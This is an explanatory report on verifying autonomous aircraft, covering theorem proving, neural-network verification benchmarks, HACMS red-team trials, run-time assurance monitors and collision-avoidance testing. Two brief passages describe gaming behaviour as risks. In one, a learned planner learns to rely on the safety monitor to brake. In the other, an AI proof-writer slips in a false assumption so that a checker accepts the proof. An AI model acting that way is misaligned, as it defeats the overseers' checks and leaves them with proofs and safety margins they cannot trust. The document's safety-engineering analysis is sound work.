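The number of states limits what a model checker can do. Every extra true-or-false fact can double that number, and a distance stored as a 16-bit number can multiply it by 65,536. Engineers therefore replace the distance with coarser values such as "near" and "far", but then they can't use the model to check whether "near" leaves enough room to stop. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, use model checkers on a ground robot and warn that such simplified models quickly lose fidelity.

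### Theorem proving for software

Like Dijkstra with his halving routine, a theorem prover reasons about all the states together instead of listing them, so the size of the numbers hardly matters. Engineers supply the program, the specification and usually some invariants, which are statements that remain true at every step of the program. The tool fills in routine proof steps and checks the rest. Anyone with the same tool can then recheck the finished proof. If the attempt fails, the engineers may not know whether the program is wrong or they have missed a step in the proof.

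Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, describe two large examples. The seL4 microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of a computer's memory. Its developers proved that about 10,000 lines of C meet the specification, that the kernel can keep programs from interfering with each other, and that the compiled code behaves as the C does. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C used in aviation, with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the code it translates.

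Human labour limits how much software can be formally verified. Fisher and colleagues estimated in 2017 that people with doctorate-level training could use the most demanding tools to verify programs of about 100,000 lines.

### The fence proof

Theorem provers can also handle motion if engineers add equations for speed and position to the model. KeYmaera X, for example, checks proofs about programs that control moving machines. The proof for the supply aircraft is short enough to do by hand.

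Let d be the distance in metres to the nearest point of the fence and v the aircraft's speed. After the monitor's limit is reached, t seconds pass before the aircraft starts to slow, and it then loses b metres per second of speed every second. It covers v·t metres during the delay. Braking takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b) metres. The stopping sequence must therefore begin while

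d ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the aircraft needs 60 metres to stop, 10 during the delay and 50 while braking.

The proof that this is always enough uses the spare distance s = d − v·r − v²/(2b), where r is the remaining delay. The invariant is that s never falls below zero.

- During the delay, d shrinks by v metres each second. The term v·r shrinks at the same rate, because r falls by one second each second. So s stays the same.
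- During braking, r is zero and d still shrinks at the rate v. Since v falls at the rate b, v²/(2b) shrinks at the rate v·b/b, which is also v. So s stays the same again. If the aircraft brakes harder than b, s grows.
- When the aircraft has stopped, v is zero and s equals d. Since s is not negative, neither is d.

One second into the braking, for example, the aircraft has slowed from 20 to 16 m/s and used 18 of its 50 metres. The remaining 32 metres are exactly the distance it needs to stop, 16²/(2 × 4).

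The argument works for any positive speed, delay and braking rate, and for a fence of any shape, because the aircraft can't travel more than the stopping distance in any direction. But an aircraft that starts the sequence with exactly 60 metres left stops on the fence, which violates R1's formula because the distance must stay above zero. A limit of 61 metres would fix this small mistake.

The proof assumes all of the following:

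- The aircraft starts inside the fence with at least its stopping distance to spare.
- The measured distance is never greater than the real one. If it can be 8 metres too great, the limit has to rise by 8 metres.
- The measured speed is never lower than the real speed over the ground. A real speed of 21 m/s needs 65.6 metres.
- The delay never exceeds 0.5 seconds, including the wait for the monitor's next check. At ten checks a second, that wait alone can use up 2 metres.
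- The aircraft doesn't speed up during the delay, while the planner is still flying it. If it gained speed at 2 m/s², it would need about 65.4 metres.
- Once braking starts, the aircraft loses at least 4 m/s of ground speed every second until it stops, even with a full load, a weak battery and a tailwind. At 3 m/s² it would end up almost 17 metres outside the fence.
- After stopping, it stays where it is until it lands, and any drift stays within the spare distance.
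- No other program cancels or overrides the stop, as the emergency program did in the model-checking example.
- The monitor's computer keeps running, executes the program as written, and doesn't round the limit down.
- The fence on the map is in the right place and doesn't move towards the aircraft during the flight.

Testers have to check these assumptions separately.

Finding the invariant was easy because the aircraft slows at a constant rate or faster. For rotors whose thrust depends on airspeed, tilt and battery charge, engineers may have to search a long time for one. The arithmetic also becomes harder, because the running time of general methods can grow extremely fast with the number of variables.

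### Reachability analysis for motion

Reachability analysis can help when nobody has found an invariant, for example because a neural network controls the motion. Engineers supply the equations of motion, the controller, a range of starting states and a time limit. The tool calculates a set that contains every state the system could reach in the next fraction of a second, and repeats this up to the time limit. If the sets never include a forbidden state, the system cannot reach one from that starting range within the time limit.

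Suppose the supply aircraft is travelling at between 19 and 20 m/s when it starts to brake, and loses between 4 and 5 m/s each second. After one second its speed is between 14 and 16 m/s, and after two it is between 9 and 12 m/s. The range has widened from 1 m/s to 3 m/s. The tool widens it further, because it replaces the exact set of reachable states with a shape that is easier to calculate with but includes some states the aircraft can't reach. If that shape crosses the fence, the engineers don't know whether the aircraft could. They can split the starting range into smaller pieces and analyse each one, but this takes more computing time.

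*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 control problems. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration as it follows another car, which suddenly slows down. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart. The tool has to show that for the next 5 seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The network receives five numbers, such as the gap and the car's speed, and the starting speed can vary by only 0.2 m/s.

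This kind of proof covers 5 seconds from a narrow range of starting states. The fence proof has no time limit and covers every speed, but a person had to find the invariant. Sasaki and colleagues say that most research verifies networks in isolation, and that reasoning about them as part of a moving machine remains a key challenge.

### Bounding a neural network by hand

Each neuron in a typical network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Many networks then replace a negative total with zero. Every step is simple arithmetic, so a tool can calculate how much a small change in the input could change the output.

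A toy landing network compares the brightness of two neighbouring patches of ground, x and y, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One neuron calculates x − y and another calculates y − x, and both replace negative results with zero. The network adds their outputs to get a contrast score and reports an obstruction if the score is 0.35 or more. When x is 0.6 and y is 0.5, the score is 0.1, so the network reports a clear site. Engineers want to prove that it would still report a clear site if camera noise changed each brightness by up to 0.1.

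Bound propagation carries the possible range of values through the network:

1. With noise, x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and y between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. So x − y lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and the neuron that calculates it outputs between 0 and 0.3.
3. Likewise y − x lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and its neuron outputs between 0 and 0.1.
4. The score therefore lies between 0 and 0.4.

Since 0.4 is above 0.35, this doesn't prove the property. But no noisy picture can score 0.4, because x would have to be greater than y and less than y at the same time. Splitting the problem into two cases removes the error. If x is at least y, only the neuron for x − y can be positive, and the score is at most 0.3. If x is less than y, the score is at most 0.1. Both are below 0.35, so the property holds for every combination of noise in the range.

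More advanced tools bound each neuron's output with a sloping line instead of a fixed number, which can make splitting unnecessary. In this example, z = x − y ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. Over that range, one neuron's output is at most 0.75z + 0.075 and the other's is at most 0.075 − 0.25z. Their sum is at most 0.5z + 0.15, and since z can't exceed 0.3, the score can't exceed 0.3.

In constraint solving, engineers write the network as a set of equations and have a solver search for a noisy picture that violates the property by scoring at least 0.35. If the solver shows that there isn't one, the property holds. Each neuron either passes on a positive number or outputs zero, so two neurons give at most four combinations to rule out, while fifty can give more than a million billion. The best current tools use bounds to determine the state of as many neurons as they can, split the problem into cases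 for the rest, and do the calculations on graphics processors.

### What the tools can prove in 2026

The 10,000-neuron network in the Department of Defense's guidance dates from 2018. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a network with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values per picture. Each problem in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 24 groups of problems, compared with 16 in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

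The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Its results varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Property | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of five inputs | 139 proved and 47 refuted, out of 186 |
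| Classifying photographs with a large network | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the label | 18 proved, out of 18 |
| Classifying photographs with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range doesn't alter the label | 123 proved, out of 200 |
| Recognising objects in a room | 466,000 to 7.4 million | A tiny camera movement doesn't alter the label | 93 proved and 6 refuted, out of 100 |
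| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels don't alter the label | None proved and 36 refuted, out of 45 |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all the properties for the large photograph network but about 62% of those for the transformers, which are far smaller. A transformer, the design behind most language models, contains more complicated arithmetic than the photograph network. The 94% also depends on which problems people submitted. Almost a third involve small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest. But the people who submitted some of the picture problems had removed the easy ones.

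Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then makes more mistakes. One group of networks in the competition sorts small photographs into ten classes. Among those trained to tolerate pixel changes of 2/255, the most accurate network labels 85% of photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and stable for 60%. Among those trained for changes of 8/255, the best accuracy falls to 58% and the best provable share to 35%. Such a loss of accuracy would be too large for the supply aircraft, because R2 allows only 1 bad landing site in 100.

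The verification tools have bugs too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or had no valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties hold, 77 more than α,β-CROWN could prove. ACT gave ten faulty answers on other networks, so this result may be a breakthrough or an error. The transformer problems can't show which, because their designers had filtered out cases with known counterexamples. Civil aviation accepts a proof only from a method that never declares a false property true, so a company would need more than a good competition score to use one of these tools as evidence. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

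### Why correct recognition resists specification

Most of the picture properties in the competition concern stability. Each starts from a particular picture and requires the network to give the same label to every picture that differs from it only slightly. A network that wrongly labels a picture of a wire "clear" can pass this test by labelling all the nearby pictures "clear" too. To avoid that, people choose starting pictures that the network labels correctly, but the proof then covers only pictures close to those.

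The neighbourhoods are small. In the problems about objects in a room, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The supply aircraft's camera moves by metres during a landing, and a passing cloud can change every pixel by much more than 1/255. Engineers could prove stability around 10,000 pictures and still have no proof that covers the next picture the camera takes.

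R2 requires a statement about the ground. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out that safety requirements refer to objects and their locations, not to pixels. A wall can be brick or glass, and sunlit or half hidden by grass, so nobody can define a wall in terms of pixels.

One way around this is to use a second network as the definition. In another competition task, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network under test estimates the distance from the picture. The tool can check the estimate against the distance given to the generator. It has to cover only five inputs, which are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The best tools solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 properties and refuting 12. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator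 can produce, so it excludes fog if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog.

Zheng and colleagues prefer to have the perception network output an explicit list of objects, with positions and uncertainties, and to focus proofs on the parts of the system that use the list. Engineers could then prove that the supply aircraft never lands within 3 metres of a listed obstacle. They would still need sampled testing to check whether the list includes the wire.

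### Proof on real aircraft: HACMS

The US military research agency DARPA tried these methods on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012 and aimed to stop hackers from taking control. Researchers worked on a small quadcopter whose software anyone could inspect, and Boeing engineers applied the results to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. The programme covered ground vehicles as well.

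A team of professional attackers, led by Draper, tested the vehicles before the researchers changed anything and again after each of three 18-month phases. According to Fisher and colleagues, the attackers had six weeks each time and access to all the design documents and source code. They could attack only remotely, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. In the first test, they disconnected the quadcopter's operator during flight and flew the quadcopter themselves.

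By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code, and the attackers failed to break in. The researchers had proved three properties of the software: it never misuses memory, it rejects any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motor controls. The last property sets no deadline, so a command that took effect a minute late would still satisfy it. The researchers had not proved that all of the code flew the aircraft correctly.

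In the second phase, the researchers installed seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, where it separated the critical programs from an unproved camera program. The attackers started with full control of the camera's section. They destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't affect the flight or break out of the section. The Little Bird withstood the same kind of attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. For the supply aircraft, this suggests that a company could protect a proved fence monitor from a faulty or hacked planner on the same computer.

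In the last phase, both aircraft gained a proved program to keep them inside a set area, much like the supply aircraft's monitor. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) states that nobody has yet hacked the Little Bird. Draper's final report credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but says that vulnerabilities remained, including a way to make one of the aircraft violate its boundary. Draper's account deserves more weight here, since its team carried out the attacks and DARPA was promoting the method. Six weeks of failed attacks are also only a sample of the possible attacks, although a demanding one.

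DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks, and the Air Force planned to try follow-on tools on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

### What a proof costs

The seL4 team spent two person-years designing and writing the microkernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine improving the team's tools. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of code. The CompCert compiler, also a practical product, took three person-years for code and proof together. Fisher and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler has a short specification, that the output must behave like the input, while a correct microkernel cannot be described so briefly. A compiler also works in separate stages, which its developers can prove correct one at a time.

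At seL4's rate, proving a 200-line fence monitor correct would take just under three months. It could well take less time, because the monitor's specification is a single inequality, but the company would also have to find someone with the skills. By a 2006 estimate, the world had fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts.

Weaker properties take much less effort to prove. Facebook's Infer tool checks a programmer's change in under ten minutes, but only for a few kinds of error, such as using a missing piece of data. Fisher and colleagues also recommend writing the code and its proof together, testing first to remove obvious bugs, and proving only the parts on which the rest depends. For a vehicle, engineers will still have to debug everything they haven't proved, so an official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine is too optimistic in arguing that the extra spending at the start practically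 eliminates debugging.

These figures come from projects in which people wrote the proofs. AI systems can now write long proofs that checkers such as Lean accept, including proofs of major mathematical theorems. The checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so engineers don't have to trust the AI system. AI could therefore take over much of the proof writing, which is the largest part of the work. If AI had done nine tenths of the proof work on seL4, for example, the total human effort would have fallen from 13 person-years to about three.

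VNN-COMP provides a measured example of AI reducing the work needed to build a verification tool. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Vibecheck came second in the main track with 3,108 problems solved, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from Vibecheck. α,β-CROWN builds on years of published research, which Vibecheck's developers could also use. But Vibecheck is an ordinary program that may contain bugs, and a clean competition record is weaker evidence than a proof that an independent checker has accepted.

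AI saves less work in deciding what to prove. Zheng and colleagues want AI models to draft specifications and point out missing assumptions, with independent checks wherever engineers can define a correct result. If an AI system can't prove the fence property, it might add an assumption that the wind never blows, and the checker would accept the resulting proof. Someone who knows the aircraft has to read the assumptions and reject that one. The testers also have to measure how quickly the aircraft slows in a tailwind, which takes the same number of flights whether a person or an AI writes the proof.

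## Put a run-time monitor around what cannot be proved

The fence proof applies only once the supply aircraft starts to stop. Until then the learned planner flies it, and nobody can prove that the planner will never steer it toward the fence. Engineers can still prove that the aircraft will stay inside the fence if they surround the planner with a few simple parts that can overrule it, an arrangement called run-time assurance.

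1. The planner flies the aircraft. It can be a neural network about which nobody has proved anything.
2. Ten times a second, the monitor calculates how far the aircraft could travel before a fallback program brought it to a halt.
3. If that would leave too little room, the monitor triggers a switch.
4. The switch cuts off the planner and connects the fallback to the rotors.
5. The fallback, a short program that engineers have proved correct, stops the aircraft and lands it.

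Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. Sha applied it to aircraft in 2001, aiming to use "simplicity to control complexity".

### What the proof leaves out and what it must cover

Call a state of the aircraft recoverable if the fallback, once in control, can keep the aircraft inside the fence from there. Let R be the set of recoverable states, and let τ be the time between two checks plus the time a switchover takes. The monitor leaves the planner in control in state x only if

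Reach(x, τ) ⊆ R

Reach(x, τ) contains every state the aircraft could enter within τ seconds under any commands. If the condition holds at one check, the monitor can wait until the next check to switch to the fallback, and the aircraft will still be recoverable then, even if the planner sends the worst possible commands in between. The same reasoning applies to every later check, so the aircraft never leaves the fenced area. The argument depends on what the rotors can do, not on the planner's weights.

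Leaving out the network increases the stopping distance that the monitor has to allow. Engineers can't assume that a planner they don't understand will hold its speed during the half-second delay, so the allowance for a stop from 20 m/s rises from 60 metres to about 66.

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the goal as ensuring that a learned component does not affect safety, even though it may still behave in ways its engineers did not expect. Safety then depends on the other parts of the system, so the proof has to cover each of those parts or state what it assumes about them.

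- **Sensors.** The monitor can't rely only on the planner's satellite receiver, because jamming could mislead both.
- **Timing.** The half second might consist of 0.1 seconds for the sensor reading, 0.1 waiting for the next check, 0.1 for calculation and switching, and 0.2 for the rotors to respond. If a cheaper computer adds another 0.1, the aircraft needs about 68.5 metres and can end up 2.5 metres outside the fence.
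- **The switch.** It has to work when the planner's computer has frozen or is flooding it with commands.
- **The fallback.** It has to work from every state in which the monitor may call it, including with a full load and a weak battery. Stopping and landing works over a field but not over a river.

### What the guidance requires

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269, sets out this architecture for uncrewed aircraft. It applies to any function that engineers haven't developed to accepted aviation standards, such as a neural network or an off-the-shelf part.

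F3269 adds an input manager, which checks data before the monitor uses it. It rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and looks for readings that contradict each other. If the satellite position jumps 50 metres in a tenth of a second while the speed sensor reads 20 m/s, at least one of the two readings is wrong.

The designer also has to set two limits. For the supply aircraft, the outer limit is the fence, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the distance at which the monitor switches to the fallback. To set it, the designer must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

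A system can have several monitors and fallbacks. F3269 defines their coverage as the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one fallback can deal with it, and it forbids relying on them in any other conditions. If the supply aircraft's monitor works everywhere but its only fallback needs dry land, flights over the river are not covered. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the standard while it was in draft, say designers can either build a new monitor or fallback to cover such a gap or keep the aircraft from flying there.

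They also write that the monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they constrain. If a planner's failure could kill people, engineers have to develop its monitor to the strictest assurance level.

F3269 is less strict about unnecessary interventions. It recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate but leaves the number to each aircraft's specification. It also advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth, which could happen if the monitor returned control to a planner that immediately steered the aircraft toward the fence again.

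In the test execution part of its September 2025 autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense describes run-time assurance, in which a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test can take over and guide the vehicle to a safe condition. Testers can then try more aggressive behaviour without losing the vehicle, and can swap in any algorithm that fits the wrapper's interface. The department warns that the wrapper adds complexity, takes computing time and must itself be verified. Defining the safety boundary is also hard when it depends on many variables.

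The guidebook suggests that the wrapper might use machine learning to detect anomalies. This is reasonable as an extra warning, but a learned monitor that was the only safeguard for R1 would be about as hard to prove correct as the planner. Zheng and colleagues use no learning in the final safeguard. They want a verified controller to take over from the learned one, and test results to help set the threshold for the switch.

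### A decade of service on fighter aircraft

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. F3269 uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example, with the human pilot as the unproved controller. Auto GCAS predicts the path of a last-moment recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

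A student pilot fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, reports that the pilot was less than four seconds from death when the system pulled the aircraft up. Shapiro also reports that testers made 103 flights up to 2010, with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. By the failure-free rule, this record supports a failure probability below about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence, provided the trials were independent and resembled real emergencies.

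Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground collision avoidance system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The page is several years old, so the current totals are probably higher. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into terrain, but this seems to be the design goal, which engineers based on past accidents.

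Unnecessary recoveries appear to be rare, though the evidence is one pilot's recollection, quoted by Fighter Sweep, of three in 1,000 hours of flying by a test squadron. The US Navy is to start installing the system on two of its jets, according to Aviation Week, and Israel will put it on F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

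A more recent programme used NASA software designed around F3269. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes 53 flights, totalling 61.3 hours, in a civil research aircraft with a commercial autopilot. The system avoided the terrain when the team recreated past crashes, and it made few unnecessary interventions. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

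These programmes are good evidence that a monitor and a simple fallback can work on real aircraft, but weaker evidence that they can work with neural networks. Trained pilots seldom steer toward the ground, whereas a badly trained network might approach its limits on every flight, and the monitor could fail each time. F3269 has appendices on a machine-learning autopilot and on a neural network that controls an uncrewed aircraft, but worked examples can't show how often the monitor would have to intervene.

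### Missed and false interventions

A monitor has to act early enough to catch real dangers but late enough not to interrupt safe flights. In *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, Skoog sets out how the designers of Auto GCAS ranked their goals: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and only then prevent collisions. This order makes sense because a fighter is rarely about to crash, and its pilot can switch the system off. In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms mattered most to their trust. Too many false interventions can therefore lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected when a collision is imminent.

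Testers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety. This showed the earliest moment at which pilots would not consider an intervention premature. The system has to act between that moment and the last one at which a recovery would still clear the ground, an interval called the "nuisance budget".

LeClair and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad outcome and propose limits for light aircraft.

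| Outcome | What happens | Proposed limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | The system works as designed but intervenes when it doesn't need to | 1 in 1,000 when cruising over mountains, and up to 1 in 10 at very low heights |
| Induced risk | An error makes the system intervene and puts a safe aircraft in danger | 1 in 10,000 near airports, 1 in 100,000 en route |
| Unresolved threat | The system responds to a real danger but fails to prevent the collision | 1 in 1,000 |

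They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a reminder that safety systems can cause accidents. They measure a system's overall effect by a risk ratio, which is the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. If a fleet would have had 100 crashes without the system, and the system fails to prevent 10 of them and causes 5 new ones, the ratio is 0.15.

Flight trials alone can't check the strictest of these limits. Showing with 95% confidence that induced risk occurs less than once in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 flight hours with no occurrence, or 34 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. LeClair and colleagues therefore call for large numbers of randomised simulations.

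For the supply aircraft, testers can measure both kinds of error by comparing the monitor's log with an independent record of the aircraft's position. A crossing without a timely stop is a missed intervention. Unnecessary stops are harder to identify, because nobody knows what the planner would have done next. Testers can replay the flight in simulation with the switch disabled, or fly inside a much larger safe area while the monitor records when it would have acted but leaves the planner in control.

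### Forcing the switch

The planner heads for the fence in at most 1 flight in 1,000, so testers have to make it happen. The Department of Defense recommends giving them an interface for altering sensor readings, injecting software faults and overriding the control program. The supply aircraft's testers could draw a fence across the middle of an empty range, so that the aircraft would still be over the range if it crossed. They could then steer it at the fence with different loads and winds, and freeze the planner's computer on some of the runs. The department cautions that injected faults may not capture the complexity of real ones.

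The Auto GCAS team had to use a real mountain for some of its tests. Skoog's 2009 slides describe the plan. The team would simulate every run first and start with runs on which the pilot could delay the recovery by at least 4 seconds and still miss the ground. For recreated accidents, it would cut this margin to 3 seconds, then 2, then 1.5, and stop sooner if the crew became uncomfortable. Staff in a control room would monitor each run and could call it off.

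Testers also need to look for accidents that can happen without triggering the monitor. Auto GCAS relies on a terrain map, so it can't protect a pilot from a hill that the map puts in the wrong place. The Waymo cars that entered a closed stretch of freeway in 2026 hit nothing, according to the company, so a monitor that checked only for imminent collisions would have had nothing to detect. Testers can start with the list of hazards from STPA, ask which measurement would reveal each one, and stage the hazards that no measurement would reveal.

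A monitor can also change the behaviour of the pilot or planner it protects. Auto GCAS shows pilots two converging arrows as a recovery approaches, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that this cue could alter how they fly. Similarly, if developers reward a learned planner for fast deliveries and train it with the monitor switched on, it may learn to approach the fence at full speed and rely on the monitor to brake. Developers can avoid this by penalising every intervention during training.

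### How wide to make the margin at the fence

The supply aircraft's monitor must act at least 66 metres from the fence, plus a margin for position error. Suppose the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the aircraft needs the full 66 metres to stop. The planner's ordinary routes stay at least 66 metres from the fence, but some run alongside it. The monitor ignores direction, so it also stops those flights if they enter the margin. If each extra metre of margin stops another 2 deliveries in 1,000, the choice of margin looks like this.

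| Margin | Breaches per 1,000 real encounters | Good deliveries aborted per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 metres | 159 | 8 |
| 8 metres | 23 | 16 |
| 12 metres | 1.3 | 24 |
| 16 metres | 0.03 | 32 |

Developmental and operational testers would see different results from this table. In 200 staged encounters, developmental testers would expect four or five breaches with an 8-metre margin and would almost certainly see none with a 16-metre margin. In a field exercise with 300 deliveries, operational testers would see about 5 aborted deliveries with the narrower margin and 10 with the wider one. The exercise would have only about a 1 in 4 chance of including a real encounter, so they would see the extra aborted deliveries but probably not the reduction in breaches. If the Army wanted 97% of deliveries to arrive in time, the 16-metre margin would fail R3 even without jamming or bad weather.

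The Army could set the margin from the exercise results alone, but it would be weighing observed deliveries against breaches it had not observed. It would do better to agree on acceptable rates for both before either test. R1 allows no breaches, so the proof also needs a firm maximum for the position error, which a normal distribution doesn't have. If the error exceeded that maximum, the input manager would have to detect the fault and land the aircraft.

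Engineers can also improve the trade-off between breaches and aborted deliveries. If they halved the typical position error, an 8-metre margin would have the same breach rate as the 16-metre margin does now, with half the aborted deliveries. Slowing the aircraft near the fence would help even more, because at 10 m/s it needs only about 20 metres to stop. The monitor could instead ignore aircraft flying alongside the fence, but the proof would then have to cover a sudden turn toward it.

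### Tasks without a safe fallback

Stopping is a good fallback for a small rotorcraft over open fields. A car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind, and one that pulls over needs a gap in the next lane. In dense traffic, engineers may not find any manoeuvre they can prove safe from every state, because the outcome depends on other drivers. F3269 states that some uses may not fit its architecture.

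One reply is to restrict the operating conditions. A shuttle that travels at walking pace in its own lane can nearly always stop safely. The restriction follows the standard's rule on coverage, but it excludes the task that prompted the objection.

Engineers can also prove a weaker claim, for example that the car never causes a collision if the driver ahead brakes no harder than a stated limit and the driver behind reacts within a stated time. Testers can then measure how often real drivers break those assumptions. The proof would not cover a crash in which another driver broke one of them.

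F3269 allows a person to serve as the fallback, which helps only if that person is paying attention. If a distracted passenger takes five seconds to find the controls, a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 150 metres in that time.

The most practical reply is to accept an unproved fallback as long as it makes a crash less likely. LeClair and colleagues argue that a ground collision avoidance system doesn't have to be perfect, since it acts when a crash is already likely. This argument works less well for a car in heavy traffic, which is often close to other cars, so a cautious monitor would intervene frequently. Each unnecessary emergency stop could cause a collision. A developer who relies on such a fallback has to show by sampling that it prevents more crashes than it causes, which will take many miles of driving.

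## Check proofs and tests against each other

The supply aircraft stays inside its fence (R1) only if its rotors can slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second. The fence proof assumes this, and only trials can confirm it. Trials can also miss failures, and a proof can lead testers to one they would never have thought to stage. The best-documented example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Different teams examined it by simulation, automated search, proof and flight test while its developers could still change it.

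### Millions of simulated encounters

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on large airliners. Both track nearby aircraft and tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a certain vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. A variant for uncrewed aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns instead. Engineers count a failure when two aircraft have a near mid-air collision, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

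The designers of TCAS based its rules on the geometry of flight paths. For ACAS X, designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, then used an optimisation program to fill a large table with a score for each piece of advice in each situation. The scoring penalises near collisions heavily and also applies a small penalty to alerts, to discourage needless ones.

To test the table on realistic encounters, engineers built a statistical model from nine months of radar tracks over much of the continental United States (*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025) and drew random encounters from models of this kind. According to results cited in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee et al., 2018), near collisions fell from 4.4 per 10,000 with TCAS to 3.6 with ACAS X in a set of 75 million encounters. In a smaller set, alerts fell by half.

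These totals are good evidence that ACAS X is safer overall. But it could still cause some near collisions while preventing a larger number, and random encounters seldom include the worst cases.

### A search for likely failures

Lee and colleagues searched for the worst cases with a program that learns by trial and error. The program chose how the simulated pilots flew when they weren't responding to advice, and was rewarded for causing a near collision and for using likely manoeuvres. It found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. The team also ran ordinary random simulation on the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time, and found no near collisions.

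In some three-aircraft failures, all three pilots received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they flew towards each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Many of the other failures required a pilot to fly very unusually, for example by first doing the opposite of what ACAS X advised.

The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed. A second search of the same size found 39 on which only TCAS failed. These results are consistent with the random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer, but they show a drawback of having fewer alerts. ACAS X tends to alert later, which can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending steeply.

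When a search ended without a near collision, the team couldn't tell whether none was possible or the program had missed it.

### A proof compared with 648 billion table entries

ACAS X can't prevent every near collision, because no advice will help two aircraft that are already too close. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore worked out a safe region for each piece of advice, within which the aircraft can't have a near collision if the pilot follows the advice. They proved this with a theorem prover, then checked the advice ACAS X gives at all 648,591,384,375 points in its score table.

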